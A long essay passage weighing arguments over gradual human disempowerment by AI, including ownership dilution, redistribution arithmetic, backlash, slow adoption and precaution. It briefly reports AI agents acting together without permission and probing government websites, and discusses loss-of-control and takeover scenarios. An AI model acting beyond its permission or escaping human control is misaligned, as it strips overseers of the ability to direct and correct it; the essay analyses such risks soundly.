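Davidson's doubts about a total loss of control are strongest when very few people are in charge, since a small group can coordinate more easily than a large one. He expects power to be more concentrated than in his scenario. So by his reasoning, humans are most likely to keep control over machines when most people have already lost their say.

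### What it takes to direct what one owns

Kulveit thinks AI could leave everyone disempowered even if it does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. Davidson would worry much less about gradual disempowerment if AI met that standard, so their disagreement isn't just about what "aligned" means.

Kulveit doubts that people with formal power would keep real power. Medieval kings had a large say in customs duties and could spend the money. Britain's tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but in practice today's king has no such say and can't spend what it collects. An automated economy might similarly collect income in the name of human owners who had little say in how it was used.

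A commenter pointed out that the British monarchy first lost power through violent conflict, not gradual change. Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament, and James II was deposed. Later kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully, after seeing what happened to monarchs who resisted. The commenter thought this looked more like a violent AI takeover in some countries followed by surrender in the others. This is a good objection to the example, but it doesn't refute Kulveit's point that a title can outlast the power it once described.

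Kulveit also expects a government's AIs to serve the institution instead of the officials who nominally run it, so those officials would approve decisions they had not really made. If the AIs obeyed the president personally, the country would be turning from a republic into a dictatorship, which Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to fight. Davidson asks why officials would not notice the problem and change the AIs' goals, and why an AI loyal to the state would not pursue the state's formal aims, such as protecting its people. Kulveit's dilemma is more of a problem for citizens than for Davidson's argument, because ordinary people lose influence whether the AIs serve the institution or the president, while a president with obedient AIs keeps it.

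*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, a post that Kulveit recommends, argues that humans would lose economic control even if they started out owning everything. It uses the same example as Duvenaud, the landed aristocracy, who fell behind because most industrial growth went to new businesses. Investors can buy a fund that covers the largest companies, but they can't easily buy a share of every start-up. Shareholders also know far less about a company than its managers do, so they can usually prevent only the worst abuses. The post predicts that AI managers will widen this gap in knowledge.

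The post adds an argument about dilution. If newcomers capture a fraction $\ell$ of the original owners' share in each "economic generation", then after $n$ generations the owners keep

$$(1-\ell)^n$$

of what they had. The post says that even a 1% loss eventually leaves them with almost nothing. But at that rate it takes about 69 generations to halve their share. At 50%, which the post thinks is closer to historical experience, they have less than 1% left after seven generations. The size of the loss therefore matters a great deal, and nobody knows what it would be for AI.

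The newcomers in the Industrial Revolution kept what they earned, but an aligned AI that founds a company for its owner passes the profits to that owner. One commenter compared this to an aristocracy that owned a certain percentage of the capital and also had that percentage of industrialists and workers devoted to enriching it. The dilution argument therefore works only if some AIs keep their earnings. The post concedes that there is little direct economic incentive to build such AIs, but predicts that researchers, criminals or a gradual push for more autonomy will eventually produce them.

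The gap between owners and managers is a better objection, but it affects owners unequally. Someone who holds a few shares through a pension fund already has almost no control over a company. A founder with a majority of the votes can replace the managers, and could probably replace an AI manager too if it was aligned. So small investors would lose control to managers well before large ones did.

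### What the poorer half would receive

Under full automation, people's incomes would depend on how much capital they owned and how much output had grown. Suppose that output is 100 and the labour share is 60%, so wages come to 60 and income from capital to 40. The poorer half of the population earn a quarter of the wages and own 2% of the capital. Their income is

$$0.25\times 60 + 0.02\times 40 = 15 + 0.8 = 15.8.$$

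Now suppose that full automation ends wages and raises output to 1,000, all of which goes to owners of capital. With 2% of the capital, the poorer half receive 20. They are about a quarter richer than before, but their share of income has fallen from 15.8% to 2%. If output reaches only 500, they receive 10 and are more than a third poorer, in an economy that has grown fivefold. They break even when output has grown by a factor of

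$$\frac{15.8}{0.02\times 100} = 7.9.$$

That takes about 70 years at 3% growth a year and about eight years at 30%. If wages disappear early in the boom, people have to live through the years in between without them, and many would sell the few assets they had. The growth needed also depends heavily on their starting share of the capital. With 5%, they break even when output has grown 3.4 times, but with 1% it has to grow 15.4 times.

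The 25% and 2% are assumptions, but American data suggest that 2% is not absurdly low. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) reports that 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022, even after that figure had been falling. About 25% have no wealth or owe more than they own. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and apparently well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. If 42% of people own no shares and the coefficient for shares is at least 0.9, then the half of Americans with the fewest shares own less than 2.5% of them.

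People also hold capital as real estate, which makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. But Trammell, an economist at Stanford, and Patel, who hosts a podcast, think that an ordinary house would gain little value from automation, since it isn't used to make robots or chips. The companies most likely to gain are often closed to small investors. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold about 19% now. In the discussion of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a defender of Kulveit's view noted that most people in the United States and Canada then had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Another commenter answered that such rules would exclude AIs at least as strictly, and so would do more to concentrate wealth among well-connected humans than to move it to machines.

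The model also holds everyone's share of capital constant, which probably overstates how well the poorer half would do. Trammell and Patel revisit the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that the rich pull ever further ahead because they save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. Workers can use only so many tools, so when owners accumulated more capital, their returns fell and wages rose. Allen's account of how British wages recovered in the nineteenth century relies on much the same process. Robots that can work without people stay useful as they multiply, so Trammell and Patel expect Piketty to be right under full automation. If everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95. The highest that any country has recorded is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If the rich kept saving more and earning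 higher returns, the gap would keep growing.

### Who would vote for a transfer and who would enforce it

Governments could prevent most of this with taxes. Suppose that a government taxes all income at a flat rate $t$ and divides the revenue equally among everyone. The poorer half then receive this share of output:

$$0.02(1-t) + 0.5t = 0.02 + 0.48t.$$

When output is 500, a tax of about 2.4% brings them back to 15.8. A tax of about 29% restores their original *share* at any level of output. When output is 1,000, that gives them 158, ten times what they had before automation. Many rich countries already collect a larger part of national income in tax. The model leaves out any effect of the tax on growth, but even a much poorer economy than this one could afford to support everyone.

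Most voters would have reason to support such a tax, because it benefits anyone with a below-average income, and when capital is this concentrated, that is nearly everyone. Trammell and Patel think redistribution should become easier under full automation, as long as democracy lasts. Governments would no longer need to reward hard work by letting people keep high earnings, and voters tend to see income from inherited capital as less deserved than wages.

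However, owners could move their capital abroad. Today a factory has to be near skilled workers, but one without workers could be almost anywhere, including international waters. Faster growth would also speed up the move. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If she earns 5% a year and puts all new investment in the other country, it takes about a decade before she has twice as much there. If she earns 100% a year, it takes at most a year. They therefore think a tax high enough to contain inequality would require countries to cooperate, and cooperation would be harder than it is now. The country that attracted the most capital might soon outgrow all the others combined, and would have little to fear from sanctions.

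Drago and Laine, who compare AI revenue to oil revenue, are more pessimistic about whether governments would want to redistribute. They argue that once people no longer bring in money, powerful organisations have a reason to invest in them only if they can threaten those organisations' hold on power. They add that a government that taxes AI companies heavily to fund a basic income may fall behind its rivals. They also cite a history of inequality that attributes every large reduction in it to total war, revolution, state collapse or pandemics. That history gives us reason to doubt that governments would impose the 29% tax, but less reason to doubt that they would impose the 2.4% one, which would leave society enormously unequal but nobody poorer than before.

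Drago and Laine probably give too little weight to motives other than money and fear, given that Britain abolished slavery while it was still profitable. But their comparison of oil-rich autocracies shows how much depends on the rulers. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant deaths were still 109 per thousand that year. Drago and Laine adopt the explanation of the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog that credible threats of revolt push such rulers to build welfare states, but they doubt that such threats would work against a government with AI surveillance and armed drones.

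A tax passed by majority vote has little effect if nobody collects it. Tax inspectors, judges and police officers now enforce taxes, and most of them live on wages and would gain from the transfer the tax funds. If machines do those jobs, enforcement depends on whoever controls the machines, who may be the people with the most to lose from the tax. A legislature that kept control of the machines could still make owners pay, but owners would have a strong motive to take that control away.

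Davidson suggests that the government use taxes on AI to give everyone some money, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. In the model, giving the poorer half about 16% of the capital once lets them keep their original share of income without yearly transfers.

Kulveit replied that people who live on investments depend more on the state, because the state enforces property rights. Davidson asked why this would be any truer than today, when property already depends entirely on the state. A commenter standing in for Kulveit answered that someone who loses her savings now can still go to work. In the model, if a government today seized everything the poorer half owned, they would lose 0.8 of their 15.8 in income, or about 5%. Under full automation, they would lose all their income. An endowment is safer than an annual payment that a government can quietly cut, but its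 owners would have no other income if a government took it.

Trammell and Patel think people could still have political power after they stop being necessary for production, because power can also come from the ability to destroy. They admit it would take some imagination to give people enough of this ability to demand a say but not enough to ruin the world. They compare giving people this power to going to the gym, which replaced some of the exercise people used to get from physical work. But giving people this power might require the consent of those who would prefer them to be weak, which going to the gym does not.

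### A few rulers instead of none

Davidson has the stronger argument about ownership. If AIs are aligned and their owners insist on keeping them aligned, it is hard to see why every human would lose influence. Neither Kulveit nor the post on capital ownership convincingly explains how the most powerful people would lose theirs. A critic can use this against the claim that gradual disempowerment would probably end with nobody in charge.

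Accepting this reply means giving up much of what the argument from past progress was meant to defend. Davidson accepts that states may lose their incentive to serve citizens whose work has no economic value, and that power may pass to a small number of owners, executives and officials. He calls this a risk and does not offer it as reassurance. The owners who keep their income are, in his words, only "a small fraction" of humanity. In a democracy, most citizens are supposed to be able to dismiss the people who govern them, so a country where only that small fraction had any influence would not be a democracy, even if it still held elections.

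Some people who worry about disempowerment would consider this outcome much better than a world that no human controls. Human rulers may care about their families or reputations, and some may be generous. But Drago and Laine point out that people outside the ruling group could no longer work their way into it. Today someone with talent and no money can found a company that defeats a rich one, partly because money doesn't easily buy talent. Once anyone with enough computing power can copy the best engineer or strategist, money buys talent directly, and people without money have nothing scarce to sell. Drago and Laine's best case is a richer, more unequal and unusually static Norway. Everyone there lives well, but a family might be powerful because an uncle once worked at OpenAI, and people without much capital have no chance of affecting the wider world.

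## The narrower reply that societies will correct course

Drago and Laine's rich but static Norway would take years to arrive, and people who saw it coming might stop it. Critics who make this reply can accept that AI would weaken people's influence at first, as long as something halts the loss before it becomes permanent. They disagree about what would halt it. The economist Tyler Cowen relies on rivalry among the powerful, while Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences expects the public to fight back. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, hopes AI agents will represent people individually.

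### Rivals who rarely collude

Cowen replied to Kulveit and colleagues in a February 2025 Marginal Revolution post, *Gradual Empowerment?*. He called theirs one of the smarter arguments he had seen but was far from convinced, and asked when humans were ever in control. He argued that, with or without AI, a single person has almost no bargaining power against a society that unites against her. Yet societies hardly ever unite against anyone except extreme criminals, he said, because people don't collude enough. He expected the same of AI, since Chinese and American systems seem unlikely to collude, and even rich people seldom do. He also expected AI to have many owners, because people were already copying the Chinese model DeepSeek for very little money. He thought "checks and balances forever" was by far the more likely outcome.

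Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't require humans ever to have been in control. Courts and procedures prevent even a large majority of voters from ordering a company to switch off a data centre tomorrow. But voters have some influence over what companies may do, and they could lose it.

Evidence from 2026 supports Cowen's expectation of many rivals. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the leading models had become nearly indistinguishable and that models anyone can download were more competitive than ever. In July 2026, hundreds of agents acted together without permission, but they all came from one developer, so the incident doesn't show whether rival developers' systems would cooperate.

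The larger problem is that gradual disempowerment doesn't require collusion. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960 as individual farmers switched to tractors because they were cheaper. People are in a much stronger position because, unlike horses, they can own property and vote. But without property and votes, a lack of collusion among employers would not be enough to protect them.

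Rivalry helps a person most when the rivals want something she has. Two firms competing for a bookkeeper will bid up her wage, but even a thousand firms won't pay her more than it costs to replace her with software. They would still compete to sell her things, which would keep prices low for as long as she had money. Cowen has a good answer to the fear that AIs will unite against humanity, but a much weaker one to the fear that nobody will need to hire humans.

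### Conflict and backlash

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička argues that writers on gradual disempowerment count only the feedback that makes it worse and leave out the people who would notice what was happening, organise and resist. He imagines workers who have lost their jobs or their autonomy forming an anti-AI movement, opposed by a bloc of people whose living depends on AI companies. He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union, with its stronger protection for workers, might absorb job losses better than the United States, so he thinks a uniform worldwide loss of influence is unlikely.

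Jedlička thinks society could react before the technology arrives. He uses "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations of very powerful AI change society enough to redirect AI's development. A prediction of disempowerment might then turn out false because it alarmed the people who could prevent it.

His criticism is slightly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that economies, states and cultures can also correct one another. But they do describe people as mostly losing power quietly, partly because they expect security forces equipped with AI to contain any revolt.

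Jedlička cites two English revolts against machinery. The Luddites began breaking textile machines in 1811. Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime the next year, the government sent about 12,000 troops, and the machines stayed. The farm labourers who smashed threshing machines in 1830 were more successful. Jedlička relies on the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, who concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale, which made the 1830 revolt the most effective machine-breaking of the century. Even so, the courts hanged 19 of the rioters and transported nearly 500 to Australia.

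Jedlička also points out that AI threatens highly skilled workers, who may be better at organising than farm labourers were. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for almost five months in 2023 and won a contract that stops studios from requiring them to use AI. This correction came early, but it worked because the studios could not make films without the writers, and better AI would weaken that advantage.

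Conflict is therefore likely, but the people who start it may lose. Jedlička acknowledges that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order for decades or permanently. Like Bostrom, he warns against judging the odds from the societies that survived.

### The pauses of 2026

People did react to AI in 2026, long before it could do all human work. Employees of AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training, and Anthropic said it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training its latest models after its agents probed American government websites.

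The pauses were short. Within two months OpenAI had released two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his weekly newsletter, *AI #195*. The same issue, from 19 November, advertised a protest at Anthropic on the day it first sold shares to the public.

Some changes may last longer. Zvi reported in *AI #196* that OpenAI had published figures on how well its models predict text and proposed using them to pace development across the industry. By early December, Zvi wrote in *AI #197*, OpenAI was also letting some form of outside evaluators work inside the company, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had set out what he thought AI legislation should include. The companies are also trying to shape any correction that comes from Congress. Zvi wrote in *AI #191* that a leaked draft bill Anthropic had been promoting there was weaker than a rival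 proposal.

Jedlička can count all this as the kind of feedback the disempowerment scenarios leave out. But the companies stopped because their agents had broken rules in ways anyone could recognise as a failure. Kulveit and colleagues worry about employers hiring fewer graduates and officials relying more on AI advice, neither of which led the companies to stop. OpenAI's proposed measure would also miss these changes, because it would show that models were improving but not how many decisions people had handed over to them.

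The companies also decided for themselves when to pause and when to resume. Public anger, employees' objections, and fear of lawsuits or of losing control of their own systems may all have influenced them. If outsiders had little influence, the pauses are evidence that developers can be careful, but only weak evidence that the public can make them careful.

### Slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of an AI method from the products that companies build with it, and both from the much slower process by which people and organisations change how they work. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but a hospital still has to test the product built on it, retrain its staff and work out who is liable for mistakes.

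Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity, which had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole buildings around production lines, which also meant reorganising the work and hiring differently. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades too. They explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

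Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. A tool for detecting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One sign it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. Failures like this make hospitals cautious, and regulators often require this caution.

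The 2026 data on firms mostly fit this view. The share of American firms using AI, measured by the same Census Bureau question, rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported in August. At that pace, half of firms would use AI in a little under five years, although adoption of new technology often speeds up midway.

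Other figures make AI adoption look much faster. Stanford HAI put it at 88% of organisations and nearly 53% of the population within three years, ahead of the personal computer and the internet. The figures differ partly because they count different things. Most American firms are small, and an organisation can count as an adopter if one department uses a chatbot. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to measure hours of use. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

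Software is a good test because programmers took up AI early. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, without a matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Writing code was evidently not the only bottleneck, since someone still has to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade people to use it. As long as that work needs humans, the people who do it have bargaining power. But firms have a strong reason to remove such bottlenecks, as with code review at Anthropic.

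The employment data are less reassuring. In August 2026, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. A critic can reasonably say that the effect is small for the economy as a whole and that young people can choose other careers, but gradual disempowerment might also begin this way, with firms no longer hiring beginners, experienced staff noticing little, and fewer people learning enough to supervise the machines later. Stanford HAI adds that firms expect larger cuts than they have made so far in nearly every business function, and that people who rely heavily on AI may develop skills more slowly.

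### What institutions do with the time

*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that slow change can still be unlike anything before it, and that Narayanan and Kapoor infer too quickly from AI's gradual effects that it will resemble past technologies. Electrification took forty years, and factories still needed workers afterward. If AI also takes forty years but firms then need no workers, the slow pace will have given people longer to prepare without changing the outcome.

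Narayanan and Kapoor answer that work will change instead of disappearing. They expect more and more jobs to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking that they do it, much as many factory workers now monitor machines. They don't expect people to approve every decision, because they think such approval either becomes a rubber stamp or loses out to a less safe competitor, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues say. They rely instead on audits, on monitoring that alerts a person when something goes wrong, and on automatic shutdowns.

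Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to drive most of this, because poorly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. In their example of self-driving cars, Waymo was cautious and became the leader, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close. The example is persuasive about safety, but like Freethink's exploding cars, it shows customers punishing products that fail them. Software that reliably replaces a firm's clerks doesn't fail the firm, so the same pressure doesn't apply. Narayanan and Kapoor also explicitly leave out military AI, so their argument doesn't address the worry that rulers will no longer need soldiers.

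They don't claim to know what comes after the world they describe. In a keynote that July, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, such as AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves. He added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. The acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic is not such a discontinuity, but it makes it riskier to assume that there won't be one.

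Even if the pace stays slow, societies have to use the time to prepare. In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, a 2026 follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor still expect AI to affect jobs slowly, but they note that criminals can misuse it without waiting for organisations to adopt it. They want society to become more resilient to such misuse, for example by improving the computer security of schools, hospitals and power grids. They admit that the American government has done little of this, and blame decades of accumulating vetoes and procedures.

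Rewriting the tax system for an economy with few wages would be much harder than securing a hospital's computers, and the same vetoes could block it. The case for slow adoption is the best supported of the four replies, but the conclusion that institutions will adapt needs evidence about institutions. Its own proponents are pessimistic about institutions in the country where most of the leading developers are.

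### Agents that bargain for people

Krier's proposal in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) starts from the economist Ronald Coase's idea that people can settle many conflicts by making deals when bargaining takes little time and money and everyone's rights are clear. Bargaining usually takes too much of both, so governments make general rules or nobody does anything. Krier thinks personal AI agents could change this by negotiating constantly on their owners' behalf.

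Suppose night flights cost each of 10,000 residents near an airport the equivalent of $5 a month, or $50,000 in total, and are worth $30,000 a month to the airline. If the residents each paid the airline $4 a month to stop, everyone would be better off. Today they don't, because negotiating would cost each of them more than the $5 at stake. If AI agents could negotiate for ten cents per resident, the deal would go through. The same agents could read a 900-page bill and tell a voter which clause affected her, or find the other people who objected to it.

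This would remove one advantage of the powerful, who can afford lobbyists and lawyers. It also fits Davidson's suggestion that each person should have an AI to represent them politically. But in the example the residents pay $40,000 a month to stop the night flights. If the law had given them a right to quiet, the airline would have had to pay them to fly at night, and it would have stopped without being paid. The agents find the deal in either case, but who pays depends on the rights people start with, and an agent has nothing to offer on behalf of a resident with no money and no legal rights.

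The quality of the agents matters too. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues had language models bargain over prices as buyers and sellers, and found that different models got significantly different results for their users. Some also overspent or accepted unreasonable deals. If better agents cost more, rich people would win more negotiations.

An agent could also quietly serve someone else. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Zvi quotes in a discussion of AI juries, warns that powerful parties will press AI firms to slant their systems. Kulveit similarly argues in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* that the more capable a system is, the more likely it is that a powerful company or government built it, whereas people imagine a faithful representative running in their garage. For individuals to have such representatives, they would first have to gain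 a lot of power that bureaucracies, states and corporations now hold. Models that anyone can download weaken this objection, if they stay nearly as good as the best ones and people can afford to run them.

### When every rescuer weakens together

Kulveit's main answer to the hope of correction broadens the earlier point about redistribution. He says people keep moving the hard part elsewhere, as in a shell game. They answer worries about wages by pointing to the state, worries about the state by pointing to democratic institutions and culture, and worries about culture by pointing back to the economy or the state. Kulveit grants that each reply is reasonable on its own. But economies, states and cultures all come to rely less on people at the same time, and each comes under more strain when it has to compensate for another.

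A calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that markets, governments and public opinion each have an 80% chance of protecting people's influence, and that one success is enough. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is

$$0.2^3 = 0.008,$$

or less than 1%. If a single cause makes them fail together, it is 20%. Someone who studies the three separately could be right about each of them and still underestimate the danger 25 times over.

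Kulveit gives a good reason to expect some correlation, but he does not show how strong it is. Elections depend on constitutions as well as on wages, and might outlast the need for workers by decades. A commenter on *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* asked for detailed examples, such as what the state might look like in five years, because abstract arguments had not settled the matter. Another asked why modern economies already support so many people who contribute nothing to them. One answer was that people who contribute care about those who don't, often because they are relatives. This protects people regardless of their own usefulness, but the protection would be less secure if their relatives were no longer useful either.

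### The conditions for correcting course

A small model shows how much depends on timing. Let $L$ be the share of their influence that people have lost. Each year the loss tends to grow by a fraction $g$ of itself, as firms and governments copy one another. People push back with the influence they have left, $1-L$, and $r$ measures how effective they are. The yearly change is

$$\Delta L = L\,[\,g - r(1-L)\,].$$

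If $g$ is 10% and $r$ is 20%, the turning point comes when people have lost half of their influence. At a loss of 30%, the loss shrinks by 1.2 percentage points the next year, and at 60% it grows by 1.2 points. Beyond the turning point, people continue to lose influence even though they are resisting as hard as they can.

Suppose the loss stands at 30% and nobody resists because nobody has noticed. After five years it reaches 48%, and people who start resisting then will slowly recover. If they wait another year, it reaches 53% and they won't recover. The numbers are invented, and the model leaves out revolts that succeed against the odds. But it explains how Jedlička could be right that people will resist while Kulveit is also right that they may still lose. Slower adoption would lower $g$. Honest personal agents might raise $r$, and surveillance would lower it.

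People therefore have to notice the harm early, but a gradual loss is hard to notice. Outside evaluators can help, but companies can keep the evaluators' evidence from the public, as Anthropic did with METR's. People may also blame the wrong thing. Jedlička remarks that the political effect of layoffs depends less on whether AI caused them than on whom the public holds responsible. Even people who notice the harm may not know how to stop it. Zvi reports that many people in the AI debate now say they oppose handing the future over to AI, but complains that most have no plan for avoiding it.

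They also need leverage when they act. The screenwriters had it because the studios needed scripts. A summary of a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo in *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* describes how people might lose it. Organisations delegate more to AI because humans are slower than machines. People then get less practice, so their abilities decline and resistance becomes steadily harder.

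Finally, the change has to be reversible. Kulveit and colleagues fear a loss that is "effectively irreversible", and a choice can become hard to undo even if nobody enforces it, as happened with railways. Jedlička mentions Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, which largely settled a dispute over how far apart the rails should be. The Great Western Railway's wider track had done better in speed trials, but other companies had already laid about seven times as much narrower track. The Great Western did not finish converting its lines until 1892. A tax office that had relied on AI for twenty years would find it harder to switch back, because it would have to find people who still knew how to do the work.

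Organisations can prepare for this by keeping people in practice. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American airlines, encouraged them to have pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of autopilots could erode pilots' skills. A tax office or a court could do the same with its staff. This practice would cost money every year and bring no visible benefit until something went wrong, so a company competing on price would be unlikely to adopt it unless its rivals had to as well.

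## The narrower reply that restrictions on AI must be justified case by case

Requiring every tax office and airline to keep its staff in practice would restrict how they use AI. Some critics reply that anyone who wants such a restriction must first justify it for each particular use with evidence of harm. They treat "beneficial by default" as a rule about the burden of proof. Critics can follow this rule without believing that technology is always good, just as a judge can presume a defendant innocent without believing that most defendants are.

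### Permissionless innovation

Thierer (2014), in *Permissionless Innovation*, argues that people should generally be free to try new technologies and business models, and that society can deal with any problems later unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. His main example is the internet, which nobody could legally use for business until 1989. In 1982 an MIT handbook warned students that sending email for profit over ARPAnet, the internet's predecessor, was illegal. The officials behind the rule probably could not imagine online shops or search engines, and there were no online shopkeepers yet to complain about it.

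The best argument for requiring case-by-case justification is that people harmed by a product can often tell that it harmed them, but they rarely know about an invention that a regulation prevented. Even the prospect of regulation can prevent inventions. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, cites a finding that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability.

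The philosopher Max More's *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) also puts the burden of proof on people who propose restrictions. More says they should count lost opportunities as fully as direct harms, and consider a restriction only if the harm would be severe and has a significant probability. He would also give priority to immediate threats over distant ones, more certain threats over less certain ones, and irreversible effects over temporary ones. Gradual disempowerment would get lower priority for being distant and uncertain, but higher priority for being irreversible. It also has no obvious place in More's ranking of harms, which puts threats to human life first, then health, then the environment.

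Thierer applied his rule to AI in the Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022). He would reserve the most extreme precautions for harms that are, for example, highly probable, immediate, irreversible or catastrophic. He thinks autonomous weapons already meet this test and some police profiling software may. These exceptions cover part of the disempowerment argument, since weapons and surveillance are central to what Kulveit and colleagues fear from governments. A critic who follows Thierer could oppose these uses of AI and still let firms automate their offices freely.

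For most other harms, Thierer prefers remedies that apply afterwards, such as lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection. These help people who can identify an injury and who caused it. A clerk whose employer lawfully replaces her with software has no claim, and neither does a voter whose government gives her slightly less attention because it no longer needs her taxes.

Judging each case separately can also miss harms that accumulate. Suppose that a hundred government offices each want to replace their staff with AI, and that each replacement saves money but costs citizens 0.7% of the influence they have left. No single plan looks worth stopping. After all hundred, citizens keep

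$$0.993^{100} \approx 0.50,$$

or half of the influence they started with. Regulators have the same problem with exhaust fumes, and they deal with it by setting limits for all new cars instead of asking whether each car does measurable harm. Defenders of the burden rule could likewise treat "AI in government offices" as a single case. But then much depends on who decides how broad a case is.

### Weak and strong precaution

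The main rival to permissionless innovation is the precautionary principle, a name for two quite different rules. The weak form, found in the Rio Declaration of 1992, holds that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A group of environmentalists, scientists and officials adopted the strong form at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and puts the burden of proof on the activity's proponent. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* notes that the strong form is not limited to serious or irreversible damage.

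The legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects the strong form of the precautionary principle because it "leads in no direction at all". In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003), he argues that every option creates some risk, including doing nothing. A regulator who approves a new drug may expose patients to side effects, and one who refuses it may leave them to die of the disease. A rule against every risk of harm would forbid both decisions. Sunstein thinks people overlook this partly because they mind losses more than missed gains, and partly because they assume nature is benign.

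A country that avoided nuclear power as a precaution and burned coal instead, for example, was probably taking the larger risk. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, gives an estimate of 13,200 American deaths from coal-fired power generation in 2010. That is more than three times the roughly 4,000 cancer deaths that, according to the article, experts project from the Chernobyl disaster.

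The same objection applies equally to assuming that allowing AI is the safe choice and to banning it until its makers prove it harmless, since supporters of a ban would have to count the people who die waiting for the cures AI might bring. The objection is much less effective against the weak form, which lets regulators weigh costs and focuses on the worst harms.

In practice, the weak form of precaution is similar to More's proactionary principle, although More thinks every version of precaution is biased against progress. An interviewee in the Breakthrough Institute's *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two* would make the proactionary principle the general rule and allow precaution as an exception, with the burden of proof on whoever invokes precaution. This leaves open how much proof they would need.

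### Why it matters whether a harm can be undone

David Collingridge described the basic difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it fairly easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, companies have invested in it and people have arranged their lives around it, so changing it is slow and expensive. Writers on technology now call this the Collingridge dilemma.

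*Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that societies have managed these risks better than Collingridge's argument suggests. Regulators have reduced many kinds of pollution because they understood how the pollutants did harm, even when the technology producing them was new. Flying has become very safe because engineers can build in several layers of protection and a limited number of trained organisations run the system. The hardest risks to manage include those that depend on how people and institutions respond to an invention and those that come from broad, loosely defined capabilities, and gradual disempowerment fits both descriptions.

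An example with invented numbers shows why reversibility matters so much. A technology has a 90% chance of bringing a benefit of 10 and a 10% chance of doing permanent harm worth −100. The expected value of adopting it now is

$$0.9\times 10 - 0.1\times 100 = -1.$$

Now suppose that people could find out which it is by waiting, and that the delay would reduce the benefit by 2. They would adopt the technology only if it proved good, so waiting is worth

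$$0.9\times(10-2) = 7.2.$$

But if they could undo the harm at a cost of 5, adopting now would be worth

$$0.9\times 10 - 0.1\times 5 = 8.5,$$

which beats waiting. Adopting now remains the better choice as long as undoing the harm costs less than 18.

The chance of harm is 10% throughout, so nobody could show that harm is probable. A rule that allows every technology until somebody shows that it will *probably* do harm therefore gives the wrong answer when the harm is permanent. Critics can keep the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, but they should require less proof when the possible harm is larger and harder to undo.

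Some losses of influence are much easier to undo than others. A firm that regrets automating its call centre can start hiring again within months. A country that has replaced its soldiers with machines would have to recruit and train new soldiers, possibly against the wishes of whoever commands the machines.

### Learning by using

The example assumes that people learn something by waiting. Critics can reply that people often learn about a technology's harms only by using it. If waiting reveals nothing, people face the same bad gamble afterward, on slightly worse terms. In the example, waiting and then adopting if no problem has appeared is better than never adopting only if the wait has at least a 28% chance of exposing a harmful technology.

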